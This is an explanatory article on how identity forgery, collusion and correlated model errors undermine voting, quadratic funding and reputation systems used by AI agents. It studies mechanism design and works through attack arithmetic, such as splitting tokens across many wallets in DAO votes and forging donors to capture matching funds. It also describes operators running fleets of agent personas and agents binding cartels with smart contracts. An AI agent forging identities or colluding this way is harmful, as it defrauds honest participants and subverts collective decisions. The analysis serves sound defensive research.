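# Collusion and identity forgery in voting, quadratic funding and reputation systems used by AI agents

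## Voting, quadratic funding and reputation, and two ways to cheat them

Voting, quadratic funding and reputation systems combine the inputs of many participants into one result. An election turns ballots into a decision, a quadratic funding round uses small donations to determine shares of a subsidy, and a reputation system combines customers' ratings into a score for later customers to read. Online, each participant is an account, and some accounts now belong to AI agents. An AI agent is a program in which a large language model plans a step, carries it out with software tools, checks the result and plans again. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for.

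One person can open many accounts, and the holders of separate accounts can coordinate. Both kinds of cheating are older than AI, but agents make them easier. Agents also add a third problem, which is that many of them may make similar choices without cheating because they run the same model.

### How the three mechanisms work

Under majority voting each account casts one ballot, and the option with more than half of the ballots wins.

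- Five accounts vote yes.
- Four accounts vote no.
- Yes wins by 5 to 4, even if the five barely care and the four care a great deal.

Quadratic voting is meant to give more weight to voters who feel more strongly. *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting* (Lalley and Weyl, 2014) analyses a rule under which casting v votes costs v² credits.

- Ana badly wants a yes and buys 3 votes for 9 credits.
- Ben and Carla mildly prefer a no and buy 1 vote each, for 1 credit each.
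- Yes wins by 3 to 2, although more people favour no.

Because a voter pays the square of the number of votes she buys, the price of each further vote rises roughly in proportion to the number she already has. She buys votes until the next one would cost more than it is worth to her. Its worth is her stake in the outcome multiplied by the chance that one more vote changes the result. If everyone faces about the same chance, people buy votes in proportion to their stakes, and the side with the larger total stake wins. The chance is not exactly equal for everyone, but Lalley and Weyl proved that the resulting inefficiency shrinks towards zero as the electorate grows.

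In *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods*, Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl (2018) applied the idea to donations. Under quadratic funding, a project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations, F = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)². A matching pool, a fixed sum set aside by a sponsor, covers the difference between F and what the donors gave.

- Four donors give one project $1 each: (1 + 1 + 1 + 1)² = $16, so the pool adds $12.
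- A single donor gives another project $4: (√4)² = $4, so the pool adds nothing.
- The donors paid the same in both cases, and the first project gets four times as much.

This unequal treatment is meant to counter free-riding. Someone deciding how much to give to a free software project weighs only her own benefit, so a good that helps many people a little attracts far too little money. A subsidy that grows with the number of donors offsets this shortfall. In the model of Buterin and colleagues, it does so exactly if the pool is large enough to pay the full subsidy. If it isn't, the sponsor scales the subsidies down.

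A reputation system, as Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2000), in *Reputation Systems*, define it, collects, distributes and aggregates feedback about how participants have behaved. At the time eBay added up ratings of +1, 0 and −1, while Amazon showed an average on a five-point scale. With an average:

- Three buyers rate a seller 2, 2 and 5.
- The score is 9 / 3 = 3.0.
- Three more ratings of 5 lift it to 24 / 6 = 4.0.

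A buyer who will never meet the seller again cannot punish bad service, but future buyers can if they are able to read what happened. Resnick and colleagues note that this requires the seller to keep a long-lived identity. A seller who can register under a new name can leave the bad ratings behind.

### One account, one independent participant

All of these examples calculate their results from accounts, but the argument for trusting those results is about people. Buterin and colleagues explicitly assume that the organisers can verifiably tell citizens apart. Lalley and Weyl assume a fixed number of voters who each act alone, with values drawn independently of one another. In *Concave is the New Linear*, Bennett, Vander Vos and colleagues (2026) call the first part of this, that each voter has only one account, the single-identity assumption, and show how much of the case for quadratic voting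 depends on it.

The word "independent" covers two different requirements. Quadratic voting and quadratic funding need participants who decide unilaterally, each weighing only their own costs and benefits. Both mechanisms still work if all participants happen to want the same thing. A majority vote on a factual question, such as whether a piece of code is correct, needs voters who make different mistakes. A classical result going back to Condorcet guarantees that the majority's error rate approaches zero as the number of voters grows, provided that each voter is right more often than not and their errors are independent. The guarantee does not cover voters who share errors.

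### Forgery, collusion and correlation

A forged identity is an account that counts as a separate participant even though its controller already has another account. An actor who takes part under many forged identities is carrying out a Sybil attack.

Collusion is coordination among separately controlled participants that benefits them at the expense of the mechanism's purpose. Buterin and colleagues distinguish "horizontal" collusion between participants with similar goals from "vertical" collusion, in which an outsider or a would-be recipient of the subsidy bribes participants. Participants can collude without an explicit agreement. If they meet repeatedly, they can learn to go easy on each other by watching what the others do, which economists call tacit collusion.

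Correlation occurs when separate principals each send an agent and the agents always make the same choice because they run the same model. No hidden controller or plan is involved.

Suppose nine accounts vote on a proposal and the tally is six to three in favour.

| Behind the six yes ballots | Ballots received | If each person had voted once, on their own judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Six people who favour the proposal | 6 yes, 3 no | 6 yes, 3 no |
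| Forgery: one supporter with six accounts | 6 yes, 3 no | 1 yes, 3 no |
| Collusion: two supporters, who paid four opponents to switch | 6 yes, 3 no | 2 yes, 7 no |
| Correlation: six people whose agents share a model that misread the proposal | 6 yes, 3 no | Unknown; one judgement appears six times |

Software that receives only the ballots cannot tell these rows apart. Under quadratic voting, one person pays 100 credits for ten votes, but ten accounts that buy one vote each pay 10 credits in total, whether they belong to one forger or ten conspirators. The total price then rises linearly with the number of votes instead of quadratically. *A Liquid Perspective on Democratic Choice* (2020) points out this weakness in the case of secret vote trading.

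The remedies differ. An identity check that admits each person once would stop the forger in the table but would do nothing about the other two cases. A member of a donation cartel gains by secretly keeping his money while still drawing his share of the subsidy, so Buterin and colleagues expect loosely organised cartels to break up. A forger has no partners who could defect, so they consider forgery (which they call fraud) simpler and more devastating than collusion, and say that quadratic funding cannot get started without some control on it. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, also assigns a separate control to each failure: links from every agent to an accountable principal against Sybil attacks, market-wide monitoring against collusion, and a mix of different models against shared errors.

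There is some evidence on how much mixing models helps. In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) collected 174,384 votes from 28 language models, which approved or rejected items with known answers in four tasks, including fact-checking and code review. When one model voted repeatedly with some randomness switched on, its errors had a median correlation of 1.00, so the extra votes added almost no information. Openly downloadable models from different families still had an average error correlation of about 0.6.

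Li and Hai also give a formula for the error rate of a majority vote among infinitely many agents, Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ), where p is one agent's accuracy, ρ is the correlation and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If each agent is right 80% of the time and the correlation is 0.6, the majority is wrong about 14% of the time, compared with 20% for a single agent and zero for infinitely many independent agents. *Odds Law* (2026) expresses the limit as an effective number of independent voters, n / (1 + (n − 1)γ) for n voters with correlation γ. At a correlation of 0.1, the vote share of a thousand voters varies about as much as that of ten independent voters.

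Unlike these tasks, many votes have no right answer. If six principals all want a yes, their agents should cast six identical ballots. Correlation does harm when the model's leaning replaces the principals' wishes, and there is some evidence that this can happen. In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama-3.1-8B the profiles of real American survey respondents and asked for each person's presidential vote. The models were correct about 85% of the time but could miss a demographic group's vote share by ten points or more. Asking several times and taking the majority answer did not help, because a mistake repeated in every run also wins the majority.

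### Why it is hard to prove that two accounts are two people

*The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) argues that participants in a large network cannot check one another for forged identities unless they trust a central authority to do it for them. The paper assumes conditions that favor the defenders, in which every message arrives, nobody can jam the network, and everyone has standard cryptography. Even so, a participant receives only messages from the others. Without a trusted agency, it can learn who is behind them only through its own tests or the word of participants it has already accepted.

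To show that two identities belong to different parties, a tester must set a task that one party could not do alone, such as a separate computational puzzle for each identity with a short deadline. The puzzle has to be easy enough for the weakest honest participant, so an attacker with ρ times that participant's resources can pass as ρ participants. The tester must also test everyone at the same time. Otherwise, the attacker can solve the puzzles one after another on the same computer and create an unlimited number of false identities.

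Vouching does not prevent forged identities either. If q accepted identities can vouch for a newcomer, then q attackers can admit as many fakes as they like. Even a single attacker with minimal resources can gain extra identities when honest participants run their tests at different times. With 1,000 honest participants and a threshold of ten vouchers, the attacker can present a different identity to each of 100 groups of ten, pass each group's test in turn, and end up with 100 identities, each with enough vouchers.

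The defence holds only if all participants have nearly equal resources, all identities are validated simultaneously, and the required number of vouchers exceeds the number of attackers. Douceur considers these conditions unrealistic for any large system. The proofs are short and hard to dispute, so the argument depends on that practical judgement, which seems hard to contest for open networks. A resource test cannot rule out false identities, but it does make each one take resources to maintain. An authority may also be present without anyone noticing. Douceur's example is a storage system that named machines partly by their internet addresses, and so depended on the body that hands out addresses.

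### What AI agents change

Douceur's paper opens with a remark by the media scholar Judith Donath that one can have "as many electronic personas as one has time and energy to create". Time and energy used to be a real constraint, because a persona that could withstand a closer look needed a posting history, replies to other people and a consistent manner, and somebody had to write all that. A language model can now write it. In Douceur's terms, if the test is plausible conversation, then ρ is roughly the number of agents an operator can afford to run. The cost per persona has almost certainly fallen, but good measurements are lacking, so the size of the drop has to be inferred.

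Coordination also gets faster. Human conspirators have to find each other, agree, and watch for defectors, whereas an operator can direct a thousand agents with one instruction. Agents with different principals may also be able to prevent defection. Reid and colleagues recommend smart contracts, programs on a blockchain that execute an agreement automatically, as a way for agents to make binding promises in honest bargaining. A cartel could use the same contracts to bind its members.

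The third change means that an extra account is not always an attack. A company may legitimately run one agent that buys supplies and another that answers customers. According to Reid and colleagues, Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had more than 1.5 million agents when security researchers could establish only about 17,000 human principals behind them, or nearly ninety agents per known person. That ratio is some evidence of fabricated identities, but ordinary users running many agents could also produce it. Whether the identities are fabricated may not matter much on a discussion site, but it matters when accounts vote, collect matching funds or rate each other, because those mechanisms need a count of principals. Proof of personhood aims to make that count possible by showing that each account belongs to a person who holds no other account in the system.

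### Wallets and DAOs

Much of the field evidence comes from blockchains, which are public ledgers that many computers maintain jointly. A blockchain account is called a wallet. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026) explains that whoever holds a wallet's private key, a secret number, controls its contents, and that nobody can reverse a transaction once it is final. A program can hold a key as easily as a person can. Anyone can generate any number of keys for free, so a wallet proves nothing about who is behind it.

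A decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO) makes decisions by member votes recorded on a blockchain, usually with one vote per token held. Bennett and colleagues estimate that the treasuries of major DAOs hold more than $8 billion. In a typical vote, someone with enough tokens submits a proposal containing executable code, the system records everyone's token balances, and holders vote for several days. If the proposal passes, its code runs after a waiting period. Agents already take part legitimately. *DAO-enabled decentralized physical AI* (2026) describes the UOMI Network, where agents vote on behalf of token holders according to preset rules.

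Only about 5% of circulating tokens are used in a typical vote, and *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) cites an analysis of over 370 proposals at two large DAOs, Compound and Uniswap, in which three to five voters could decide most outcomes. This makes a token version of quadratic voting appealing. A balance of w tokens gives √w votes, so a holder of 10,000 tokens has 100 votes instead of 10,000.

However, that holder can spread the tokens over 100 wallets of 100 tokens each. Each wallet has ten votes, for a total of 1,000. In general, splitting a balance evenly over n wallets multiplies its votes by √n. With 10,000 wallets, the large holder has 10,000 votes again, and the square root reduces only the influence of people who kept a single wallet. Splitting gains nothing under one-token-one-vote, because 10,000 tokens carry 10,000 votes however the owner divides them, but that system leaves large holders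 in charge.

Reputation systems have the same weakness. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) examines a blockchain registry of AI agents that forbids operators to review their own agents. An operator can get around the ban by putting money into a new wallet and posting reviews from it. The blockchain records where that money came from, so researchers can look for reviewers who share a source of funds. Few other settings leave such a record. But new wallets cost almost nothing, so forgery rates measured on blockchains are a poor guide to rates on platforms that verify users' identities.

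## What theorems show about voting when identities can be forged

If nobody can check who is behind an account, one response is to look for rules that are false-name-proof, meaning that nobody ever gains by taking part under extra identities. Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara developed the idea for auctions in 2004. *Using Mechanism Design to Prevent False-Name Manipulations* (Conitzer and Yokoo, 2010) illustrates the problem with a sale of two items that are worthless apart. The auction gives the items to whoever values them most, and each winner pays the lowest bid that would still have won.

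- Dana bids $100 for the pair. Eli values the pair at $80, so if he bids honestly he loses.
- Eli registers under two names instead and bids $80 for one item under each. Together his bids come to $160 and beat Dana's.
- Either name would still have won with a bid of $20, because 20 + 80 = 100. Eli pays $20 twice and gets the pair for $40.

Honest bidding is the best strategy in this auction when there are no false names, but with them the items go to the person who values them less. Yokoo and his co-authors proved that when bidders may want combinations of items, no false-name-proof auction always gives the items to those who value them most. The simplest false-name-proof auction sells everything as a single lot at the second-highest bid. Extra names can then only raise the price, but the items stay together even when they would be worth more split among several buyers.

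Voting is even harder to protect against forged identities. Under majority rule, one supporter facing two opponents can win 3 to 2 by creating two more accounts.

### Why a forgery-proof rule cannot count heads

Bonifacio and Fioravanti (2025), in *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation*, give a short proof of how much a voting rule must give up to meet two requirements. The first is a mild form of false-name-proofness, under which a voter never gets a result she prefers by casting copies of her own ballot. The second, participation, means nobody gets a worse result by voting than by staying at home. The proof assumes that voters rank all the options without ties.

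Suppose Ana has voted, and a second ballot arrives that is identical to hers.

- By false-name-proofness, Ana likes the result without the second ballot at least as much as the result with it.
- By participation, whoever cast the second ballot likes the result with it at least as much as the result without it. That person has the same ranking as Ana.
- By this one ranking, each result is at least as good as the other. There are no ties, so the two results are the same.

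A second ballot identical to Ana's doesn't change the result, whether it comes from Ana or from a stranger who agrees with her. Deleting the copies one by one until one ballot of each kind is left therefore doesn't change the result either. If 99 people vote for A and one votes for B, the rule must give the same result as if one person had voted for each.

Ignoring duplicate ballots conflicts with neutrality, the requirement that a rule treat all options alike. If every voter swaps A and B on the ballot, a neutral rule swaps the winner too. Suppose there is one ballot for A and one for B, and the rule picks A. After the swap there is still one ballot for each, so the rule picks A again, although neutrality requires B. Majority voting has this problem only in an exact tie, which never happens between two options when the number of voters is odd. Under a rule that ignores duplicates, every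 divided vote between two options is a tie. Bonifacio and Fioravanti prove that when voters may hold any ranking, no deterministic rule is false-name-proof, neutral and guaranteed never to leave voters worse off for taking part.

Their mild definition makes the impossibility result stronger, but a rule that meets only that definition protects very little. One rule in their proofs discards copies and then adopts every item that appears on more than half of the distinct ballots. Suppose one voter wants nothing, another wants only Y, and a forger wants only X. X appears on one of three distinct ballots and fails. The forger then adds a ballot for X and Z and another for X and W. X now appears on three of five distinct ballots and passes, while Z and W appear on one each and fail. A script can vary ballots as easily as it can copy them, so a useful rule has to withstand extra ballots of every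 kind.

### Coin flips and vetoes

A random element removes the contradiction, because a coin can settle the ties. Conitzer (2007), in *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules*, identified every randomised rule that is neutral, never penalises voting and never rewards extra ballots, whether or not they are copies. They all have the same form:

1. With some fixed probability, choose an option at random and disregard the ballots.
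2. Otherwise, draw two options at random. If every ballot ranks the same one higher, that option wins. If the ballots disagree, flip a fair coin between the two.

Suppose 99 voters prefer A and one prefers B. Because the ballots disagree, A wins with a probability of 50%, as it would if the vote had been 50 to 50 or 1 to 99. The lone voter gains nothing from a second account, because her first ballot already forced the coin flip. The other 99 can't improve their chances by adding any number of accounts.

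With more options, A can lose even if every voter ranks it first. If there are ten options and all 100 voters prefer A, it wins only if the random draw includes it, so its chance is at most 2 in 10. Far better rules would be possible if identities were checked. Majority voting would always elect A in the 99-to-1 case. Drawing one ballot at random and following it would elect A 99% of the time and give nobody a reason to lie. But when accounts are free, each extra account a voter opens adds a ballot to that draw and raises the chance that their choice wins.

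These rules are useless for nearly every practical purpose, so the requirement may be too strict. It demands that forgery never benefit the forger, whatever the other voters do. *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting* (Wagman and Conitzer, 2008) mentions a weaker version, based on what a voter expects the others to do, which researchers had not yet studied. Majority voting would fail even this version if extra votes were free, because an extra vote for one's own side can help and can never hurt.

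A different set of rules is possible when options need not be treated equally. *False-name-proof and strategy-proof voting rules under separable preferences* (Fioravanti and Massó, 2024) studies a group that may adopt any number of items from a list. It assumes separable preferences, meaning that whether a voter wants one item does not depend on which others pass. If the rule must also give voters no reason to lie and allow every combination of items, it is false-name-proof only if each item requires either a single vote or the support of every voter.

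Nothing in between works because of what happens to the threshold when an item needs q votes out of n and one more ballot arrives.

- If the threshold stays at q, and q is more than one, a supporter whose side is one vote short can cast a copy and win.
- If the threshold rises, and q is less than n, an opponent can cast a copy when the item has exactly q votes. The item then falls short.

Forging identities gains a voter nothing when the threshold is one or n. A single supporter can already pass the item at a threshold of one, and a single opponent can already block it at a threshold of n. In both cases, the other voters cannot overrule that voter.

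Even these rules depend on separability. A hiring committee member might want Xu, be willing to accept Yves, and strongly oppose hiring both. If one vote is enough to hire a candidate and someone else has voted for Yves, she does better by not voting, because her vote for Xu would get both hired. Bonifacio and Fioravanti show that no rule can satisfy both of their requirements while using only each voter's favourite set, treating the items alike and leaving every outcome possible, when voters may have any preferences over combinations.

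### When an extra account has a price

The results so far assume that additional accounts are free. Wagman and Conitzer instead assume that each voter's first vote is free and each further vote costs c. Voters choose between two options, and each voter gains 1 if her favourite wins and 0 otherwise, so c is the price of an extra account as a fraction of what winning is worth to her.

Majority rule fails in this setting because an extra vote in a tied election raises a side's chance of winning from 50% to 100%. If winning is worth 1, that vote is worth buying at any price below 0.5. Wagman and Conitzer's rule spreads this increase over many votes. If an extra vote costs c, the leading option wins with probability min{1, ½ + c × lead}, except that a unanimous choice always wins. Each further vote then adds at most c to the chance of winning, so nobody profits from buying it. Wagman and Conitzer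 prove that no neutral rule favours the leading option more if it is false-name-proof at this cost and never penalises voting.

With c = 0.01, a lead of 25 votes wins 75% of the time and a lead of 50 always wins. In a large electorate, leads under 50 are rare even when opinion is evenly divided. If each voter is equally likely to favour either side, the chance that the rule picks the wrong winner is about 10% with 10,000 voters and 1% with a million, using a normal approximation. Wagman and Conitzer prove that this chance falls to zero as the electorate grows. *False-name-proof voting with costs over two alternatives* (Wagman and Conitzer, 2014) extends the approach to arbitrary identity costs.

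Coalitions undo most of this, because supporters can split the price of an extra account while each enjoys the full gain. Two supporters pay c/2 each, and fifty pay c/50 each. To be safe against such groups, a rule must limit the increase in the chance of winning to c/k when the number of votes goes from k to k + 1. The table compares the two costly-account rules with the coin-flip rule for free accounts, using c = 0.01.

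| Votes for A and B | A's chance: free accounts | A's chance: costly accounts, forgers act alone | A's chance: costly accounts, forgers share costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 to 1 | 50% | 100% | 55.2% |
| 60 to 40 | 50% | 70% | 50.4% |
| 600 to 400 | 50% | 100% | 50.4% |

A larger electorate makes the second rule reliable but does not improve the third, coalition-proof rule. Wagman and Conitzer prove that if c = 0.01 and each voter favours A with a fixed probability between one third and two thirds, this rule picks the minority's option at least 49% of the time as the electorate grows. The result assumes that coalition members can commit to sharing the cost, an agreement that smart contracts could enforce.

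The more promising result, for lone forgers, also has a weakness, because c depends on the stakes. If an account costs $1 and the outcome is worth $1,000 to a voter, c is 0.001 and an option with a 500-vote lead is certain to win. If the outcome is worth $10 million, c is one ten-millionth and certainty requires a lead of five million votes. The designer needs a minimum c that holds for every voter, so the voter with the most to gain determines how responsive the rule can be. Wagman and Conitzer's example of a cost is the effort of solving a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for software. If an agent can solve the puzzle, an account costs only as much as a little computing time, and c falls accordingly.

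Checking some identities works better than pricing all of them. Conitzer and Yokoo describe a procedure for a two-way majority vote. If A leads, the organisers ask for proof of identity from as many of A's voters as B has votes, plus one. They strike out any account that fails to respond and start again with the remaining ballots. When the procedure ends, the winner has more confirmed voters than the loser has accounts, so it doesn't matter how many of the loser's accounts are fake. Lopsided votes need the fewest checks, with two for a 99-to-1 vote and 41 for a 60-to-40 vote. The method still needs a check that one person cannot pass twice, which proof of personhood is meant to supply.

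### Splitting tokens across wallets

The impossibility results do not apply to one-token-one-vote, because it does not count ballots. Quadratic token voting loses this protection, but its supporters have argued that blockchain fees make splitting tokens across accounts too expensive to matter. Bennett and colleagues at Circle Research tested that argument with a model and then with voting records.

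In the model, an attacker has *a* tokens and can open any number of wallets, *n*. Moving tokens into a wallet costs *s*, voting from it costs *v*, and setting up the whole operation costs *p*. Voting may also require a minimum balance. With *c* = *s* + *v*, each of *n* equal wallets holds (*a* − *p*)/*n* − *c* tokens when the votes are counted.

No formula that converts wallet balances alone into votes can stop an attacker with many wallets from gaining votes at least in proportion to her tokens. She can choose any balance that earns some votes and fill as many wallets with that balance as her budget allows. If her budget after set-up costs doubles, she can fill about twice as many wallets and get about twice as many votes.

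Bennett and colleagues also work out the attacker's best strategy under the rules proposed to restrain large holders. These rules are concave, which means that each further token in a wallet adds fewer votes than the one before. Moving a token from a fuller wallet to an emptier one therefore gains more votes than it loses, so the attacker does best by dividing the tokens equally among all the wallets.

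The attacker must still choose how many wallets to open. Take quadratic voting with no set-up cost and no minimum balance, and let t = a/n be the tokens spent on each wallet, including fees. Each wallet holds t − c tokens and casts √(t − c) votes, so she maximises the votes per token spent, √(t − c)/t. If t is barely above c, almost all her tokens go to fees. If t is large, the square root gives her few votes per token. Setting the derivative to zero gives t = 2(t − c), or t = 2c, so she spends half her tokens on fees and keeps half in the wallets. She opens a/(2c) wallets with √c votes each, for a total of a/(2√c) votes.

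Suppose a holder has 10,000 tokens and each wallet costs 0.01 tokens.

- In a single wallet, and leaving the fee aside, the tokens give √10,000 = 100 votes.
- The best split spends 0.02 tokens on each of 500,000 wallets.
- Every wallet keeps 0.01 tokens and casts √0.01 = 0.1 votes, for a total of 50,000.

Higher fees help only a little, because the attacker's votes are inversely proportional to the square root of c. Quadrupling the cost of a wallet halves her votes. A wallet would have to cost 2,500 tokens, a quarter of everything she owns, to bring her back down to 100 votes. A fee that rose with the number of wallets a person controls would work, but charging it requires knowing which wallets belong to the same person.

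A flatter curve increases the attacker's advantage. If a wallet's votes are the fourth root of its balance, the honest holder in the example has only 10 votes. The attacker's best split gives her about 180,000, so her advantage grows from 500-fold to 18,000-fold.

Honest holders could also split their tokens, but few would want to. Bennett and colleagues explain that the best split burns a large share of the holding in fees, which makes little sense for someone who wants to keep the tokens. An attacker who expects to empty a treasury can accept that loss.

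Bennett and colleagues took the ten most recent completed proposals, as of April 2026, from each of five large DAOs. They recalculated the votes as if each DAO had used quadratic voting and estimated what an attacker with many wallets would have to spend to match all the votes cast. The second column of the table gives the cost of matching them under one-token-one-vote.

| DAO | Average cost, one-token-one-vote | Average cost, quadratic voting with splitting | Ratio |
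|---|---|---|---|
| ENS | $9.7 million | $6,600 | 1,472 |
| Compound | $11.6 million | $6,400 | 1,820 |
| ZKsync | $40.7 million | $34,700 | 1,172 |
| Arbitrum | $72.2 million | $24,000 | 3,006 |
| Uniswap | $302.6 million | $74,900 | 4,039 |

At Uniswap, an exchange for crypto tokens, an attacker who split about $75,000 across many wallets could match the votes of $300 million in tokens. The same $75,000 in one wallet would give her 0.38% of the votes she needed.

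The replay applies a hypothetical quadratic rule to real votes, and people might have voted differently under that rule. Bennett and colleagues acknowledge that a visible attack could bring out more defenders. But the attacker's votes are proportional to her spending, so ten times as many opposing votes at Uniswap would raise her cost to only about $750,000. Delegation may be a larger source of error. Token holders in these systems can assign their votes to someone else's address, and the replay applies the square root to the total at each address, so a delegate with a thousand small backers counts as one big wallet. If the backers had voted for themselves, the honest total and the cost of the attack would both have been higher. The ratios are so large, however, that the conclusion probably still holds.

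Bennett and colleagues suggest requiring approval in two separate votes, one quadratic and one with a vote per token. An attacker with few tokens who won the first vote by forging identities would then fail in the second. But a holder with enough tokens to win the second vote could split them among forged identities to win the first, so the arrangement is about as safe as the second vote alone and does little more to restrain a large holder who is willing to cheat.

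### Favouring the status quo

A more constructive line of work accepts that some forged accounts will vote and tries to limit the damage. It builds on *Reality-Aware Social Choice* (2017), which treats the status quo as an option in every decision. In *Sybil-Resilient Reality-Aware Social Choice*, Shahaf, Shapiro and Talmon (2019) assume that forged accounts make up at most a known share, σ, of the electorate. They want a rule with two properties: safety, meaning that forged votes cannot change the status quo against the will of the honest majority, and liveness, meaning that honest voters can still change it however the forged accounts vote.

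If everyone votes, a supermajority rule can stop forged accounts from passing a proposal that most genuine voters oppose, while still letting genuine voters pass proposals without the forged accounts' support. A proposal passes if its share of the votes is above ½ + σ/2, where σ is the share of accounts that are forged. If 20 of 100 accounts are forged, a proposal needs more than 60 votes.

- If it gets 61 votes, at most 20 of them are forged. At least 41 of the 80 honest voters support it, which is a majority.
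- If all 80 honest voters support it, it passes even when every forged account votes against it.

The method stops working when forged accounts reach one third of the total. With 34 forged accounts in 100, a proposal needs more than 67 votes, but there are only 66 honest voters. Liveness is guaranteed only when all honest voters agree. If 20 forged accounts in 100 oppose a change, it needs support from 61 of the 80 honest voters (76%). If 30 oppose it, it needs support from 66 of the 70 honest voters (94%).

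Abstention weakens the guarantee because honest people who don't vote cannot outvote forged accounts. Meir, Shapiro and colleagues (2020), in *Sybil-Resilient Social Choice with Partial Participation*, study a rule that adds imaginary votes for the status quo, which amounts to requiring a supermajority. Let σ be the share of accounts that are forged and μ the share belonging to honest people who abstain. If all the abstainers might favour the status quo, safety and liveness are compatible only when 3σ + 2μ < 1. With 10% of accounts forged, honest abstainers must make up less than 35% of all accounts. If the honest people who vote are a random sample of all honest people, the condition relaxes to 3σ + μ < 1, meaning that less than a third of the ballots cast are forged. Meir and colleagues prove that no other rule can exceed either limit.

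The earlier impossibility results do not apply to this approach, because it gives up neutrality and does not guarantee that forgery is unprofitable. An operator who prefers the status quo can still use forged accounts to block changes that most people want, but cannot use them to force a change through. Preventing forced changes is a sensible priority when a passed proposal can empty a treasury and nobody can reverse the payment, but less so when delay is itself dangerous.

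The designer also has to estimate σ in advance, and if her estimate is too low, a proposal can pass without the support of most honest voters. Suppose she allows for 10 forged accounts in 100 and requires more than 55 votes, but 20 accounts are forged. A proposal can then pass with 56 votes, 20 from forged accounts and 36 from the 80 honest voters.

The guarantee depends on something outside the voting rule to keep forged accounts scarce. Shahaf and colleagues rely on methods for detecting fakes, which they expect to reduce the share of forged accounts but not eliminate them. Low turnout makes the guarantee harder to achieve. Meir and colleagues cite a vote on the city budget in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in which 7.5% of about 64,000 eligible residents took part. At that turnout, no rule can meet the stricter condition, even without any forged accounts. The looser condition requires the voters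 to be a random sample of residents, which is doubtful because people with strong views are more likely to vote. Even with a random sample, an operator with about 2,400 forged accounts would control a third of the ballots.

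## Quadratic funding: the arithmetic of fake donors and coordinated donors

Forging donors under quadratic funding can bring in cash directly, whereas someone who forges votes still has to find a way to profit from any decision they swing. This is because the subsidy depends on how many names are on the donor list, and the formula needs that dependence to work for honest donors.

### Why selfish donors give enough

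Suppose that four neighbours would all use a piece of free software, and that F dollars of funding brings each of them 2√F dollars of benefit. One more dollar of funding is then worth 1/√F dollars to each.

- Without a subsidy, a neighbour gives only while another dollar is worth at least a dollar to her. That stops at F = $1, so the project gets $1 in all.
- For the group, another dollar is worth spending while the four benefits add up to at least a dollar. That stops when 4/√F = 1, at F = $16.
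- Under quadratic funding each neighbour gives $1, and the project gets (1 + 1 + 1 + 1)² = $16.

Each neighbour stops at $1 because giving another cent would raise the project's funding by about four cents. Each of those cents is worth a quarter of a cent to her, so she would only get back what she gave.

Buterin and colleagues prove the general result. Let S be the sum of the square roots of all the gifts. Another dollar from a donor who has given c raises the funding by S/√c dollars. She keeps giving until S/√c times her benefit from a dollar of funding equals 1, so her benefit from the last dollar of funding is √c/S. These benefits add up to S/S = 1 across all donors, so the last dollar of funding is worth exactly one dollar to them together, which is the condition for efficiency.

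Besides one account per person, the proof assumes that donors care only about their own benefit, know how much the others value the project, and ignore the cost of the subsidy. It also assumes that each project's value is independent of the others. In *Quadratic Funding with Incomplete Information*, Freitas and Maldonado (2022) drop the assumption that donors know one another's preferences and find that quadratic funding is then efficient only in special cases. The neighbours are one such case, because with a benefit of 2√F each does best to give $1 whatever the others give. With most other benefit functions, a donor has to guess what the others will do. In their numerical estimates, the resulting waste grows with the number of people.

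The formula has also reached AI governance: *Resourced Authority* (2026) builds on it in a proposal for public participation in governing deployed AI agents.

### One donor with a hundred names

A developer has $100 to donate to a project that he controls.

- Under one name, his gift gives (√100)² = $100 of funding and draws no subsidy.
- Under 100 names that give $1 each, it gives 100² = $10,000, of which $9,900 is subsidy.

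If n names share a total gift of C, each gives C/n, and the funding is (n√(C/n))² = nC. Splitting the gift therefore multiplies the funding by n, compared with √n for votes in quadratic voting. Each further name adds C, so if the pool can pay in full, another forged identity is worth buying whenever it costs less than C. An identity check that costs $50 to defeat would stop a forger with $40 to donate but not one with $100. The forger can also borrow the money for the gift, since it goes to his own project and comes back to him.

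*Mechanisms to Prevent Sybil Attacks in On-Chain Quadratic Funding Grants*, written by an organiser of such rounds, discusses several ways to make identities harder to forge. One is to require a deposit of 1 ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, for each account. But donors get the deposit back after the round, so a forger who borrows it pays only the interest, while an honest donor without a spare ether cannot take part. The organiser thinks advance registration of approved donors is the most reliable method, but expects it to put many donors off.

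Sponsors rarely pay the full subsidy. Pasquini (2020) points out in *Quadratic Funding and Matching Funds Requirements* that it grows roughly with the square of the number of donors, so it soon exceeds any fixed pool. Gitcoin, a crowdfunding platform for open-source software, therefore scales all subsidies down by the same factor. A project's share of the pool is its full subsidy divided by the sum of all projects' full subsidies.

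Suppose the pool holds $10,000 and the only honest project has 100 donors who give $4 each. Its full subsidy is (100 × 2)² − 400 = $39,600, so without a forger the project receives the whole pool.

| Forger's names and total gift | Forger's full subsidy | Forger's part of the pool | Honest project's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 name, $100 | $0 | $0 | $10,000 |
| 100 names, $100 | $9,900 | $2,000 | $8,000 |
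| 1,000 names, $100 | $99,900 | $7,161 | $2,839 |
| 100 names, $1,000 | $99,000 | $7,143 | $2,857 |
| 2 names, $400,000 | $400,000 | $9,099 | $901 |

The cap protects the sponsor, but the honest project bears the loss. The cap also makes extra names less valuable. With a $100 gift, the hundredth name adds about $16 and the thousandth about $2. But a larger gift can replace extra names, and two accounts with enough money can take nearly all the matching funds.

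Buterin and colleagues suggest that scaling down the subsidy sets a minimum size for profitable fraud. They calculate that if the sponsor pays a tenth of the full subsidy, a forger needs more than ten identities to profit. This calculation leaves out the direct gifts, which their capped rule also passes on to the project, and two identities are enough once those gifts are counted.

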